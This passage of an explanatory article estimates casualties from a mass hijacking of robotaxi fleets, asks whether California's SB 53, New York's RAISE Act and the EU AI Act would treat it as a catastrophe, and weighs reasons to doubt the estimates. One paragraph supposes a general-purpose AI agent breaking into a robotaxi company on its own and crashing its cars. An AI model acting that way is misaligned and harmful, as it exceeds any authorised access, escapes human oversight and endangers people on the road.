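The number of people injured in a hijacking depends partly on how quickly the company reacts. If each hijacked car had a 5% chance of injuring someone in any given minute, 5% of the cars would have injured someone after one minute, 40% after ten and nearly 80% after half an hour. A quick shutdown order would then prevent many injuries, provided the intruder hadn't blocked it. If most of the crashes came in the first few seconds, no order would arrive in time, and only a safety system inside the car that the intruder couldn't reach would help.

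Shutting down the fleet would limit the number of crashes, but it would also leave the cars stopped in the road. They would partly block the streets ambulances need to reach the injured, so the number of deaths per crash could rise.

### Would the law call this a catastrophe?

Two American state laws define a catastrophe by its casualties or property damage. California's SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does property damage above $1 billion, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. New York's governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

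The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a hijacking could pass it with fewer than 50 deaths. On the middle assumptions above, that would take about 4,000 moving cars, or a fleet of about 8,000. Stumpf reported that Waymo wants a fleet of that size by the end of 2026. On the high assumptions it would take 500 moving cars, and on the low ones about 45,000.

The $1 billion damage threshold is harder to reach. If a robotaxi costs $100,000, a figure used here for illustration, an attacker would have to destroy 10,000 of them to reach it, not counting damage to whatever they hit. A city with blocked streets might lose more than $1 billion in wages and sales, but those losses probably don't qualify, because the definition covers damage to property or its loss.

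Even a hijacking that killed thousands might fall outside both laws, because they apply to "frontier models". SB 53 defines these as models trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Waymo hasn't published how much computing power it used to train its foundation model, but a model built only for driving would probably not be general enough to qualify. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that only five to eight companies currently come under SB 53, and those it names, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop general models.

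The frontier model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. So the casualties would count under SB 53 if a general-purpose AI agent broke into a robotaxi company by itself and crashed its cars, but not if human hackers did the same thing without such an agent. In the first case, the law's duties would fall on the agent's developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk.

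The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by the reach and capabilities of general-purpose models, and includes serious effects on public health, safety and society. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but it sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. Vehicles come mainly under the EU's separate rules for approving them for sale.

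### Reasons to doubt the estimates

The strongest reason to think these scenarios are exaggerated is that there is no record of anyone maliciously taking over even one moving car. Vivek and colleagues noted that New York's accident records show at most about 30 simultaneous crashes, so nobody can check their predictions against a real event. Thomas's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt* quotes Jesse Silverberg, one of the study's leaders, as admitting that disabling 30% of midday traffic would be "a tall order". The researchers stressed that they aren't cybersecurity experts and weren't estimating how likely such a hack is.

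Newer research hasn't filled the gap. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker feeding false information to one car or to a platoon (a group of cars travelling close together), but not to a whole fleet.

The private cars in these estimates also differ more than the calculations assume. Cars from a single maker come from many model years and have different computers and flaws, and each car has a driver who can react.

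These objections are much weaker for robotaxis, which are nearly identical to one another and have no driver on board. The main limit on the harm is that the fleets are still small.

The years without a mass attack are also only limited evidence that the risk is low. Eleven years have passed since the Jeep hack, and if the chance of a mass attack had been 24% in each of them, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The real yearly risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out one nearly that high. The record for robotaxis is even shorter, since Waymo passed 2,000 vehicles only in September 2025.
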